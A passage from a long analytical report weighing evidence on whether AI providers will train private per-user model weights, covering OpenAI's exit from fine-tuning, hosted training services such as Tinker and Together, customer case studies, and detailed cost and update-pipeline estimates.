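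It is harder to tell how much demand there would have been for tuning current models. In May 2026 a customer could tune a model from April 2025 or write prompts for GPT-5.5. Many would have chosen GPT-5.5 even if a tuned version of it would have been better. So OpenAI may well have seen demand fall, but its decision to leave newer models out could have caused part of the fall. The explanation also fits RFT less well than supervised training, because RFT was used mainly for specialist judgement rather than format. OpenAI's launch notice reported that Accordance, a tax and accounting company, had seen a 40% improvement from RFT.

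Figures on use are scarce. OpenAI's count of hundreds of thousands of tuned models is from 2024 and includes every experiment, so it doesn't show how many were in regular use two years later. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With 500 customers and 2 trillion tokens, for example, the average would be 4 billion tokens per customer. Hundreds of customers is few for a company of Microsoft's size, but at that volume they were evidently doing more than experimenting.

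Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, has an explanation that would fit this pattern. Sawers reports Voss's view that a few companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, with their own specialists and hardware, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. OpenAI's service suited neither group well, because it required more work than prompting and gave the specialists less control than an open-weight model would.

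Old models also take up hardware. An adapter works only while its base model is loaded, so even a handful of customers with tuned models can keep an obsolete model running. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, OpenAI says it retires older, little-used models from ChatGPT to free resources for newer ones. Developers have guessed at similar reasons for the end of fine-tuning. One contributor to *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, thought the company had given up on fine-tuning until its new data centres provided spare computing power. A user in another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suggested that the company wanted to save money.

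Hosting costs explain why OpenAI would retire GPT-4.1, but not why it wouldn't offer tuning on GPT-5.5, which it had to run anyway. The relevant costs there would be the chips for training jobs and the engineers to support each new model. Microsoft is keeping the same older models running for tuned customers for another year, which suggests that hosting them is affordable, at least for a provider that charges for every hour a tuned model is deployed and deletes deployments that go unused for 15 days.

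Safety is a possible reason, but there is little evidence for it. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which matters more as models become more capable, and OpenAI already screened customers' RFT datasets automatically before training. But the parts of OpenAI's email that Sawers quotes don't mention safety. Microsoft also made fine-tuning easier to get in April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's notice, by expanding RFT on o4-mini to 13 cloud regions and giving customers three more models to use as graders. In June, OpenAI announced that it would also close two other developer products, one for testing models and one for building agents, which looks more like a general cutback in developer products than a response to a danger specific to fine-tuning.

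Finally, OpenAI might be moving tuning from a public service to private contracts. Its official notices refer to "self-serve" fine-tuning, so they don't rule out another kind. The company has worked with selected customers before, on the GPT-5 beta and in an earlier programme for custom models. It also invites customers who want a retired model to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, though it doesn't say whether this includes tuned versions. However, the email quoted on the developer forum says OpenAI is winding down "the fine-tuning API and platform" and doesn't mention a successor.

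The most likely explanation seems to be weak demand for tuning old models, together with strong competition for chips and engineers. This fits OpenAI's stated reason and also accounts for the abrupt change after October 2025, when the company was still preparing a wider release for GPT-5. Private contracts may continue for a few large customers, but that would make little difference to the forecast for individuals, who can't negotiate such contracts.

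### How far the exit counts against per-user updates

OpenAI's reasoning applies fairly directly to individuals. If a company with labelled data and its own engineers does better with a prompt than with fine-tuning, a person with a few weeks of mixed conversations may well do better with stored notes. Closing the service will also give OpenAI less practice at storing and running large numbers of private models. If it planned to do this for millions of people, it might have kept some paying customers as a test group.

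However, fine-tuning was unattractive in large part because customers had to collect examples, perhaps write a grader, compare the results and start again when the base model was retired. With per-user updates, the provider would do this work. It already holds the conversations, and it could spread the cost of building the system across all its users. The Copilot beta shows that a customer can have private weights without handling a training file. OpenAI could therefore stop selling customer-run fine-tuning and still build its own per-user updates into ChatGPT.

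So the exit should lower the estimate, but not by much. Suppose there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would have closed the service by now if it had no interest in per-user updates, and a 45% chance if it was working towards them. These are illustrative guesses. They are close because ageing models and scarce chips would be reasons to close the service in either case. Someone who began with an estimate of 20% would then move to about 16%.

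If tools like GitHub's, which rebuild private adapters when the base model changes, became more common, that could be a sign of per-user weight updates, because a provider with a million private adapters could hardly manage without one. It wouldn't prove it, since corporate customers would want these tools too.

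## What can customers do on hosted training services for open models?

A company can get its own weights without a closed developer's permission by paying a provider to train an open-weight model. These services usually give customers more control than OpenAI did, and often let them export the finished weights. Customers' choices are useful evidence about per-user updates, because a company could start training one model per user on some of these services today.

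### One training loop on Tinker

Customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service, run their training program on an ordinary computer, while the lab's servers do the calculations that need GPUs. The program calls four functions on the servers: `sample`, `forward_backward` (which computes the gradient), `optim_step` (which changes the weights) and `save_state`. According to the lab's documentation page, *Tinker*, the service trains only LoRA adapters.

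Thinking Machines Lab's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* goes through a complete example. The customer's program requests a rank-32 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and loads a set of school arithmetic problems. At each step, the program takes 16 problems and calls `sample`. The servers return eight answers to each problem, 128 in all, and the probability the model gave each token in them.

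The customer's computer grades the answers. The program finds the final number in each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It computes each answer's advantage as in GRPO, except that it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If only one of a problem's eight answers is right, that answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. The program drops any problem on which all eight answers got the same reward.

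It sends the other answers back with their advantages and calls `forward_backward`. The servers compute the gradient of

L(θ) = −Σₜ A · p(yₜ; θ) / q(yₜ)

where A is the answer's advantage, p(yₜ; θ) is the probability that the current weights give to token yₜ, and q(yₜ) is the probability recorded when the model wrote it. The ratio corrects for any change in the weights since then. In this example there hasn't been one, so the ratio is about 1. Then `optim_step` adjusts the adapter, and the next 128 answers come from the adjusted model.

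In the tutorial's run, the program dropped nine of the first 16 problems, which left 56 answers to learn from. The model got 9 of its 128 answers right in the first step and 10 in the tenth, so ten steps are enough to show how the loop works but not to teach the model much arithmetic.

Customers can pause training and resume it later. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints*, `save_state` saves both the adapter and the running averages that the training method uses to set its next steps. A company could therefore update each user's adapter every night by resuming from the previous night's state.

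Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker can use any grader or loss function they can program, and the lab publishes ready-made recipes, including one for SDFT. They still have to understand training well enough to choose a method and notice when it fails. One possible way around this is to have a model do the fine-tuning. In *Inkling* (2026), the lab's staff asked its model, Inkling, to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the test and the training data, ran the job through Tinker, and loaded the new weights. This is a single demonstration by the seller, and a program can easily check for the letter "e", while most things people want from an assistant are harder to check.

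### A year of growth

Thinking Machines Lab opened Tinker as a private beta in October 2025 with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. On 12 December the lab ended the waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters (the lab's *Tinker* announced both changes). The largest models on offer in October 2026 were still about that size, so later growth was mostly in variety. The lab has added more than 20 models since the launch, and most of the models on offer now accept images. Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, added audio support in July 2026.

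Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling isn't the strongest model available but is a good base for customisation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet that businesses care more about having a model they can customise than about having the smartest general one. The lab isn't trying to make money from Inkling itself. Its revenue comes from Tinker, Fortune (2026) reported at the release.

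The kind of customer has changed too. Thinking Machines Lab says its first users were researchers who knew how to train models but didn't want to manage GPUs. Business customers have since led it to focus on speed, security and running the finished models. The lab has built audit logs and private network connections, which it would have had less reason to do if it sold only to researchers. Its longer list of models doesn't show how many people use them.

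### Rival services

Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a service very close to Tinker. The customer writes the training loop and keeps the grader in its own code, while Together runs the hardware. Unlike Tinker, the service can train all of a model's weights, though not for every model. Together also sells a simpler service in which the customer uploads a dataset and Together runs the job.

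Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, has a similar service called Cortex Training in public preview. The customer's script controls the training, which can update either adapters or all the weights. The service's main attraction is probably that many businesses already keep their records with Snowflake.

Customers of Crusoe, a cloud company, choose a model, upload data and adjust a few settings. Crusoe then trains a LoRA adapter and stops charging when the model stops improving (Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*). Amazon Bedrock also runs the training loop itself when it applies reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, and can start from Amazon's grader templates (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*,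 2026).

Google's OpenRL is software that a company runs on its own cluster, not a hosted service. It gives the company's researchers a training interface, so they can write training loops while other engineers look after the machines. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) reported that Google released a research preview in June 2026 and has since donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Fireworks, which hosts open models, also appears to be previewing a service that lets customers write their own loops, but the details are unconfirmed.

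| Service | Who writes the training loop | What it trains | Where the result can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | Customer | LoRA adapters | Customer can download it |
| Together Post-Training | Customer | Adapters, or all weights on some models | Customer can download it or run it on Together |
| Snowflake Cortex Training | Customer | Adapters or all weights | Stays in Snowflake's managed environment |
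| Crusoe | Crusoe | LoRA adapters | Customer can download it or run it on Crusoe |
| Amazon Bedrock RFT | Amazon; customer supplies the grader | Unclear | Runs on Bedrock; downloads unclear |
| OpenRL | Customer | Unclear | Already on the customer's own cluster |

Some of these services are partly interchangeable. Together advertises compatibility with Tinker, and Twinkle's *Tinker Client* describes another training server that accepts programs written for Tinker. A company that built a per-user product on Tinker might be able to move it to another service without rebuilding it.

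### Who owns the tuned weights

Unlike OpenAI's customers, a Tinker customer can download an adapter, either as a small separate file or merged into a full copy of the base model, and run it wherever the base model runs. *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), from Stanford's research-computing guide RCpedia, describes Together's adapters as portable in the same way. Customers can therefore choose when to move to a better base model, rather than having to move before a provider retires the old one.

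Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers own their datasets. The lab keeps ownership of its own base models but claims no ownership of the changes customers make to them. Customers who use another developer's model must follow that developer's licence. If the contract ends for any reason other than the customer's breach, the lab will try to keep the customer's content and downloadable weights available for 30 days.

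The terms extend the lab's promise not to train on customers' content by also barring it from using the content to improve its technology in other ways or sharing it with anyone else for that purpose. The lab may still review the content for safety and compliance, and it can use technical data about how customers use the service. Other providers' assurances are less specific. Crusoe promises that customers' data and weights stay theirs, while Snowflake and Amazon stress that the data stays inside their controlled environments, which doesn't by itself rule out learning from it.

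A promise like the lab's would suit a per-user service, since people would be handing over their private messages. But it also prevents the provider from pooling what it learns from different customers, an option that a company running a consumer assistant may prefer to keep.

### What customers train

The best-documented business case comes from Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund whose investors spend much of their time deciding which articles and reports are worth reading. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes how Bridgewater's researchers trained a model on six small tasks of this kind. With simple prompts, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the investors only about half the time. Better prompts raised agreement to about 75%, and the best model reached 78.2%.

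The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that started at 44.8%. Their first attempt with GRPO brought it to about 73%, and improvements to the method took it to 84.7%. The tuned model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best general model and cost 13.8 times less to run per task.

Many of the original labels, which Bridgewater had bought from non-experts, were wrong. The researchers trained a model on these labels and then tested it on the same examples. To save expensive expert time, they asked an expert to decide only the cases where the model still disagreed with a label.

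The Decoder points out that the comparison isn't independent, because both companies have a product to sell. The comparison also predates GPT-6, and newer general models may have closed some of the gap. The cost advantage will probably last longer, since it comes from using a smaller model.

Bridgewater and the University of Illinois later used Tinker to train a model that turns questions into SQL, a database query language (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL*). They checked 2,500 examples from a standard training set and found mistakes in more than half of the reference answers. Training on a corrected set brought their model, based on Kimi K2.6, to 88.55%. They also changed the reward, because almost a third of the positive rewards in a pilot run had gone to queries that weren't fully equivalent to the right one. The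 final model scored 91.37% with one answer per question and 92.97% with a vote among 16 answers.

The human score of 92.96% comes from the original benchmark, but Zhu and colleagues tested their model on a corrected version. The model is about level with humans at best. For per-user updates, it matters more that the model is specialised to a task and contains nothing particular to Bridgewater, so almost any company with a database could use it.

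Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions about world events and did marginally better than leading general models (Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*). Among the early research users VentureBeat listed, a Princeton group trained a model to write formal proofs, and it solved 88.1% of a benchmark's problems within 32 attempts. A Stanford laboratory raised a model's accuracy at turning chemical names into formulas from 15% to 50%. On Snowflake's service, ResolveAI trains agents that investigate software failures, in jobs that use hundreds to over a thousand GPUs, and OpenHands trains coding agents.

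### One model per person

None of these customers is known to train a separate model for each person. Thinking Machines Lab's summary of its users' published results lists only tasks: financial judgment, hardware design, search, coding, audio analysis and prediction. Even Bridgewater, whose project was about taste, trained one model on the combined judgment of its experts. Some companies may be training per-person models without publishing the work.

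Customers could use these services to update weights separately for each user. On Tinker, a company could give each user an adapter and run the same training loop on all of them. Together AI says that a new job on its simpler service can continue training an earlier job's adapter if the settings match. Tinker's terms limit customers to "internal business purposes", which fits poorly with a hobbyist training a model on letters, but they allow use in a customer's own products.

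Bridgewater's reason for fine-tuning would apply to individuals too. Its researchers argue that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words, while a model can learn unspoken judgment from examples. Many people would struggle to explain why they answer some emails and ignore others. Bigio's similar experiment on his own inbox failed, apparently because his labels were unreliable. Bridgewater could have experts settle doubtful labels, but a person with inconsistent habits has no better expert on them to consult. An assistant could instead ask her about the cases where its guess differs from what she did.

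In a worked example, Snowflake's *Own Your Intelligence* trains an adapter on 200 stock-ordering decisions by a fictional distributor, which suggests that one person might produce enough data to train an adapter. Many people make 200 similar decisions in a few months, but the distributor's decisions all follow one policy. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* also advises customers to look up information that changes often instead of training on it. That would cover much of what a personal assistant has to know, such as appointments and travel plans.

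### Other reasons for the growth

Cost savings alone could explain much of the demand. Fortune notes that companies have become more conscious of their AI spending. A tuned small model can replace an expensive general one on a task that a business repeats thousands of times a day, but a private model for one person would rarely save enough to justify its cost.

Companies also tune open models because they can keep both their data and the weights. The Decoder argues that a company that gives its most valuable data to a leading AI lab risks competing with a product built on that data. OpenAI's withdrawal adds to the demand, since customers who still want to tune a current model have to go elsewhere. Some of the growth may therefore come from customers who used to tune models with OpenAI.

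Customers also use these services for research and teaching. The lab gives grants to researchers, and the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* teaches students to use Tinker from a laptop.

Together AI (2026) reported in March that it had thousands of customers and that its annual contract revenue had grown tenfold in a year. These figures cover the whole company, including customers who run models without tuning them, so they don't show how much fine-tuning has grown.

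The growth of these services weakens one argument against per-user updates. OpenAI said it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning, but specialists are still finding tasks on which trained weights beat the best prompts they could write. The growth is very weak evidence that anyone is preparing to train weights for individuals. If the services had a 90% chance of growing this much with per-user updates on the way and an 85% chance otherwise, their growth would raise a 20% estimate that such updates are coming to only 21%.

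Together AI used to serve customers' adapters on shared hardware and charge by the token, but it has discontinued this. Customers now have to rent a dedicated deployment of the base model, to which they can attach several adapters. A business can spread that expense over many users, but the change makes private weights less practical for an individual, since a hobbyist with one adapter would pay for hardware that sat idle most of the day.

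## What does one customer's update cost?

At advertised prices, training a small model on one person's conversations costs a few cents a day. But running the customised model can cost thousands of dollars a month unless many people share the hardware.

### How providers charge

Most hosted training services charge by the token. Tinker has separate rates for reading a prompt, generating an answer and training. For a supervised job, customers pay almost entirely the training rate because they supply the answers themselves. For RFT, they pay all three rates. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a discount for cached reading, which applies when the servers have recently processed the same opening text and can reuse the results. The discount is 80% on most models and 90% on Inkling 2 Small, one of the lab's own models.

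Together bills for the number of tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of passes, plus any tokens used for evaluation, with a minimum charge per job. The table compares the two companies' rates in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The Together figures come from Together AI's *Pricing*.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Tinker: reading | Tinker: generating | Tinker: training | Together: supervised training | Together: minimum per job |
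|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Together: Llama 3.1 8B) | 8 billion (all) | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 | $0.34 | $4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | $0.70 | $5.60 | $4.10 | $1.05 | $4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | $2.21 | $5.49 | $4.84 | $15.00 | $60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | Not listed | Not listed |

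A model's size is a poor guide to the price of training it. Inkling 2 Small is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its weights, and Thinking Machines bases its prices on the number of weights each token uses. Training it costs about a third as much per token as training a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights. Prices also vary by seller. Together charges a quarter of Tinker's rate for Qwen3.8-27B but three times Tinker's rate for Kimi K2.6.

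### A nightly update for one person

Suppose someone exchanges 50,000 tokens a day with her assistant, or very roughly 37,000 words. She makes 20 requests, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. This is heavy use for a person who only chats. Every night the provider trains her adapter on the day's text in three passes.

The smallest model in the table cost $0.44 per million training tokens from mid-July, as Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reported. Her bill would be:

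50,000 × 3 = 150,000 tokens

0.15 million × $0.44 = $0.066 a day, or $1.98 over 30 days

The rate was still $0.44 in November, so the cost hasn't changed. The $150 in free credits that Tinker gave new customers in July would pay for more than six years of these updates. The same routine costs $6.75 a month on Inkling 2 Small, $18.46 on Qwen3.8-27B and $144 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. A provider could cut the Kimi cost to $14.40 by training only on the most useful tenth of her text, but it would need a reliable way to choose that tenth.

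At Together's rate for a small model, her training would cost $1.53 a month without a minimum charge. With a $4 minimum per job, it would cost $120 for 30 nightly jobs or $4 for a single monthly job.

These are retail prices, and a company with its own hardware would pay less. Huynh, who works for the GPU rental company Beam, estimates that an A100, an older Nvidia GPU that rents for $1.30 an hour, can train an 8-billion-parameter model on 14 million tokens an hour. If the GPU is never idle, that comes to about $0.09 per million tokens, or 41 cents a month for this user. On the same assumption, each nightly update takes 39 seconds, so about 450 A100s could update a million people every 24 hours. Loading each person's adapter and data would require somewhat more GPUs, but the fleet would still be small for a company with millions of subscribers.

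### What a small reinforcement job costs

RFT costs more than the size of its dataset suggests, because the model generates most of the text it trains on. Suppose the provider has collected 50 prompts from the same user, each 1,000 tokens long. The model answers each one eight times, in 500 tokens, and a simple program scores the answers at no extra cost. One pass through the prompts on Qwen3-8B costs:

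| Step | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts the first time | 50,000 | $0.01 |
| Reading them again from the cache | 350,000 | $0.01 |
| Generating 400 answers | 200,000 | $0.12 |
| Training on prompts and answers | 600,000 | $0.26 |

One pass costs about 41 cents in total, so ten passes cost about $4. Ten passes of supervised training on 50 examples of the same length would cost 33 cents.

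Long answers raise the bill quickly. If reasoning brings each answer to 5,000 tokens, ten passes cost about $23. That length is realistic for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which always reasons before it answers, and at its rates the same job would cost about $1,275. RFT can be expensive even with a tiny dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single mathematics problem, it wrote about a million answers. At 500 tokens each, generating and training on them would cost over $500 even at Qwen3-8B's rates.

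Conversations with many turns add another expense, because the model has to read everything said so far before each new turn. Fireworks AI, a rival of Tinker's, gives the total as

tokens read = T × P + D × T(T − 1)/2

where T is the number of turns, P the length of the opening prompt and D the number of tokens that each turn adds. With 20 turns, a 2,000-token opening and 1,000 tokens added per turn, the model reads 230,000 tokens, although the conversation is only 21,000 tokens long when the last turn begins. Fireworks argues from this formula that Tinker is expensive for long conversations, on the assumption that Tinker doesn't cache earlier turns. Tinker's price list now includes cached rates. If those apply to every repeated token, the reading in this example costs 1.2 cents on Qwen3-8B instead of 4.5.

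According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, RFT on o4-mini cost $100 per hour spent generating answers, grading them, updating the weights and running validation tests. OpenAI did not charge for time spent waiting in a queue or checking the data for safety. In the guide's example, a six-hour job has four billable hours and costs $400. A slow grader increased the bill by lengthening the job, and customers who used an OpenAI model as the grader also paid for its tokens.

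A Tinker customer can train Qwen3-8B on 227 million tokens for $100, enough for about four years of the nightly updates described above. The comparison with o4-mini favors Tinker, since o4-mini was a more capable model and OpenAI's price included generation. Still, OpenAI's hourly rate suited companies with valuable specialist tasks and would never have suited individuals. OpenAI also charged more for using the tuned model, which it lists at $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, about 3.6 times the untuned model's launch price.

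### Costs that don't shrink with the data

A customer with 50 examples has to do much of the same preparation as one with 50,000. Microsoft advises RFT customers to measure the model's performance on 10 to 100 samples before fine-tuning, to put disproportionate effort into the grader, and to change only one setting between runs. Changing one setting at a time means paying for several runs. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking one person's update, the check costs $5, as much as two and a half months of that person's training on Qwen3-8B.

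Even automatic testing can cost more than the training. Suppose the provider asks the old and new versions of the user's model 100 test questions every night, with prompts and answers as long as those in the RFT example. Generating the answers costs about 10 cents on Qwen3-8B, compared with 6.6 cents for training. A second model then has to compare the answers, which would add about 6 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens after OpenAI's July price cut. Testing would total $4.83 a month, compared with $1.98 for training.

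The provider could update her model weekly instead. That wouldn't reduce the training bill, because each job would contain seven times as much text, but it would cut the testing bill and the number of minimum charges to a seventh. Fixed costs therefore favour less frequent updates, at least until tests become much cheaper.

Storage is a minor cost if the provider deletes old versions. Tinker's default rank-32 adapter takes up about 175 megabytes if it covers every layer type of an 8-billion-parameter model, going by the parameter count in *LoRA Without Regret*. Saving the running averages needed to resume training might bring this to 875 megabytes. At the $0.10 per gigabyte per month that Huynh reports, one copy of that size costs about 9 cents a month, and 30 nightly copies cost $2.63. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.StorageBillingEvent* specifies billing in gigabyte-hours, so deleting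 a copy early saves money.

### Who pays for the GPU afterwards

The biggest cost for an individual is usually hosting, which means keeping the model loaded and ready to answer. Some providers charge only for the tokens a tuned model processes, while others charge for renting a GPU even when it is idle.

| Provider and model | Charge for running a tuned model |
|---|---|
| Tinker | By the token; its service for finished models is in beta and covers only three Inkling models |
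| Fireworks, selected base models | By the token; in preview, on request |
| Fireworks, other base models | From $8.00 an hour for an H100 GPU |
| Together | From $5.49 an hour for an H100 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models | An hourly fee plus a charge for tokens |
| OpenAI, o4-mini | By the token, at more than the untuned model's price |

On Tinker, generating text with a tuned Inkling 2 Small costs $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.00 per million written, the same as Together charges for the untuned model. Fireworks AI limits its token-billed service to adapters for certain base models, and its price list shows no surcharge for them.

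Hosting is affordable when billed by the token. The user's 20 requests a day would cost 41 cents a month at Tinker's rates for Qwen3-8B. Huynh points out that Tinker sets these rates with testing in mind, so a company with heavy traffic would probably export the adapter and run it elsewhere.

A dedicated GPU is far too expensive for one person. Running an H100 for a 730-hour month costs $4,008 on Together and $5,840 on Fireworks AI. By default, Fireworks shuts down a deployment after an idle hour, so a hobbyist who chats for one hour each evening would pay for about two hours a day, or $480 a month.

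To bring the cost below $1 per person a month, at least 4,008 users would have to share the Together GPU, or 5,841 the Fireworks GPU. At 50,000 tokens per user per day, the Together GPU would have to process about 2,300 tokens a second on average, and more in the evenings. In June, Fireworks AI's *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?* gave a maximum of 100 adapters per deployment, too few for sharing on that scale. With 100 users on one Fireworks H100, the cost would be $58.40 per user a month.

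Very large models are even harder to share. Fireworks AI's shared deployments don't support base models compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight, according to *Deploying Trained Models*. Without compression, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which needs at least 20 of the B300 GPUs that Fireworks rents for $15 an hour. That comes to $219,000 a month, so the provider would need 219,000 users to bring the monthly cost down to $1 each. A company building its own server might avoid Fireworks' restriction.

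The hourly fee that Microsoft charges for a tuned OpenAI model is lower, but still too high for one person. In January 2025, a customer asked how to pause a charge of $1.70 an hour, or about $1,240 a month, for a tuned GPT-4o (Truong-Jones, 2025, *Hosting Costs?*). Microsoft later introduced a cheaper tier with free hosting for 24 hours per deployment, which is enough for testing a model but not for offering it to users.

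### The same history in the prompt

A provider could skip training and put the user's history into each prompt. If H is the length of the history, *n* the number of requests in a day, *p* the price of reading a token and *c* the cached price, then

daily cost = H × (p + (n − 1) × c)

The first request is billed at the full price, and the others at the cached price. This assumes that the history stays unchanged at the start of the prompt and that the server keeps it cached all day.

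Inkling 2 Small is convenient for comparison because it accepts up to 256,000 tokens and Tinker sells both training and generation on it. The nightly update costs $6.75 a month, not including the cost of testing.

| What the prompt carries | Monthly cost with caching | Monthly cost without caching |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens of notes | $0.05 | $0.36 |
| One day's history (50,000 tokens) | $1.31 | $9.00 |
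| Four days' history (200,000 tokens) | $5.22 | $36.00 |

Short notes are so cheap that a provider has no reason to replace them with weights on price alone. With caching, carrying a full day's history is also much cheaper than training on it. The advantage is larger on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, where Together's cached price is 98% below its ordinary price. Carrying a day's history there costs 62 cents a month, while training on it through Tinker costs $22.41.

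Training becomes more competitive on cost when the user makes many requests, because its cost doesn't rise with each one. On Inkling 2 Small with caching, training becomes cheaper at about 141 requests a day if the prompt contains 50,000 tokens, and at about 29 if it contains 200,000. Few people send a chatbot 141 messages in a day, but an agent working on someone's behalf can easily call the model that often. After a month, the training will also have covered 1.5 million tokens, far more than fits in the prompt. But the lower price isn't worth much if the model has retained little of that material. An agent that searches the old conversations and adds only the relevant parts to the prompt would also further reduce the cost of the text method.

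### Where prices are going

In January 2026, Tinker charged $0.40 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B, according to a copy of its price list on skills.sh. In July, Thinking Machines raised most of Tinker's training rates by about 10% and its rates for reading and generating text by about 50%. Huynh says the company attributed the increases to the rising cost of computing power. RFT customers bore most of the increase because they generate so much text.

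In October, Thinking Machines Lab said it had made the service more efficient and was cutting prices as a result. By November, generating text with Qwen3.5-9B cost $0.81 per million tokens, down from the $2.00 that took effect in July. Reading text with Qwen3.8-27B cost 62.5% less than with the older Qwen3.6 model of the same size. But for the models in Huynh's July comparison, every training rate still listed was unchanged, apart from a temporary half-price offer on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Customers could save more by switching models. For example, Inkling 2 Small costs 13% less to train than the first Inkling-Small, even though it has twice as many parameters.

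Together has cut its training prices by about 30%. Morph's *Together AI Pricing* (2026) recorded a July rate of $0.48 per million tokens for models with up to 16 billion parameters, and that rate is now $0.34. Prices for larger models have fallen by a similar percentage.

GPU rental became more expensive, so it can't explain that reduction. Together's dedicated H100 now costs $5.49 an hour, up from $3.99 in April, according to Wyse, a directory of AI tools, for the earlier price. At Fireworks, an H100 went from $6 to $8 an hour and a newer B200 from $9 to $13, according to Wyse's *Fireworks AI pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* for the April prices. Providers can still spend less per token if newer chips or better software process more tokens per hour. Thinking Machines moved Tinker to newer GPUs twice in its first year.

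Competition probably accounts for much of the rest. Fireworks charges the same as Tinker, to a tenth of a cent, for training Qwen3.8-27B and three other models. Weights & Biases' *W&B Training Pricing* lists adapter training as free during a public preview, though customers pay for the text their models generate and for storage above a free allowance. Snowflake claims, based on its own benchmarks, that its service costs up to 61% less than rivals'. The price of ordinary model use is under similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by about 80% three weeks after launch. According to Axios, OpenAI credited efficiency, and cheap Chinese models were adding to the pressure on American developers. Cheaper generation helps text memory as much as private weights. All of these price changes could have happened without any demand for per-user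 updates.

Changes in how companies bill for adapters may be more informative than changes in the rates. In 2024, Fireworks AI ran customers' adapters at the base model's token price with no hosting fee. Together's discontinued service was similar, and Plushcap's *Announcing Serverless Multi-LoRA* summarises it as hundreds of models for the price of one. Both companies later required dedicated hardware instead, which would be an odd choice if they expected a rush of customers with one small adapter per person. Fireworks has since brought back token billing for selected models. This is mild evidence for per-user updates, but a software company with a separate tuned model for each business client would also want token billing. Individuals would benefit more if token billing covered most base models and Together dropped its $4 minimum, which is 78 times what it would otherwise charge for this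 user's nightly job.

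## How quickly are deployed models updated, and how much of the work is automatic?

The coding-tool company Cursor reported in March 2026 that it could collect its users' reactions, train its model on them and release the new version in about five hours. A customer of a fine-tuning service can train a small model faster than that, but also has to choose the data, judge the result and decide whether to release it. Cursor had automated much of this work, and a provider of per-user updates would have to automate nearly all of it.

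### The steps of an update

Updating a deployed model takes seven steps. Software can do part of each step, but people still make some of the decisions.

| Step | What software can do | What usually needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Record requests, answers and users' reactions | Deciding which records to use |
| Filter and label | Remove bad records and label the rest | Defining a good answer |
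| Train | Run the job and recover from faults | Choosing the base model and method |
| Test | Compare the new version with the old one | Writing the tests and weighing mixed results |
| Release | Send requests to the new version | Approving it, on many services |
| Watch | Track complaints and unusual behaviour | Working out the cause of a new problem |
| Undo | Restore a saved version | Deciding that the update did harm |

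Training is probably the most automated step. Help Net Security reported that Crusoe's service restarts a training job after a hardware fault and saves the model at every step. The customer can deploy the finished model with one click. Crusoe also records the data and settings behind each model, so a customer who finds a problem can trace it to the examples that may have caused it.

Undoing an update is simple if the provider trains adapters, because the server only has to load the previous file. But this can't take back an email that the faulty version sent, and the user loses anything useful that the model learned in the same update.

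The amount of human work depends heavily on how often the software flags an update for a person to check. Suppose a provider updates a million private adapters every night and the software flags one in a thousand. At five minutes each, the checks take 83 hours, or one shift for about ten people. If the software flags one in twenty, the provider needs about 520 people. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that a service for individuals would need reliable automatic tests more than faster training.

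### How long a customer's job takes

Crusoe advertises a path from data to a deployed model "in minutes", which is not a measured time. Huynh's figure of 14 million training tokens an hour on one A100 GPU makes the claim plausible for small supervised jobs. At that rate, three passes through 50 examples of 1,500 tokens each would take about a minute, and three passes through 10,000 such examples would take 3.2 hours. The turnaround time would be longer in both cases because the job may wait in a queue and the server has to load the result.

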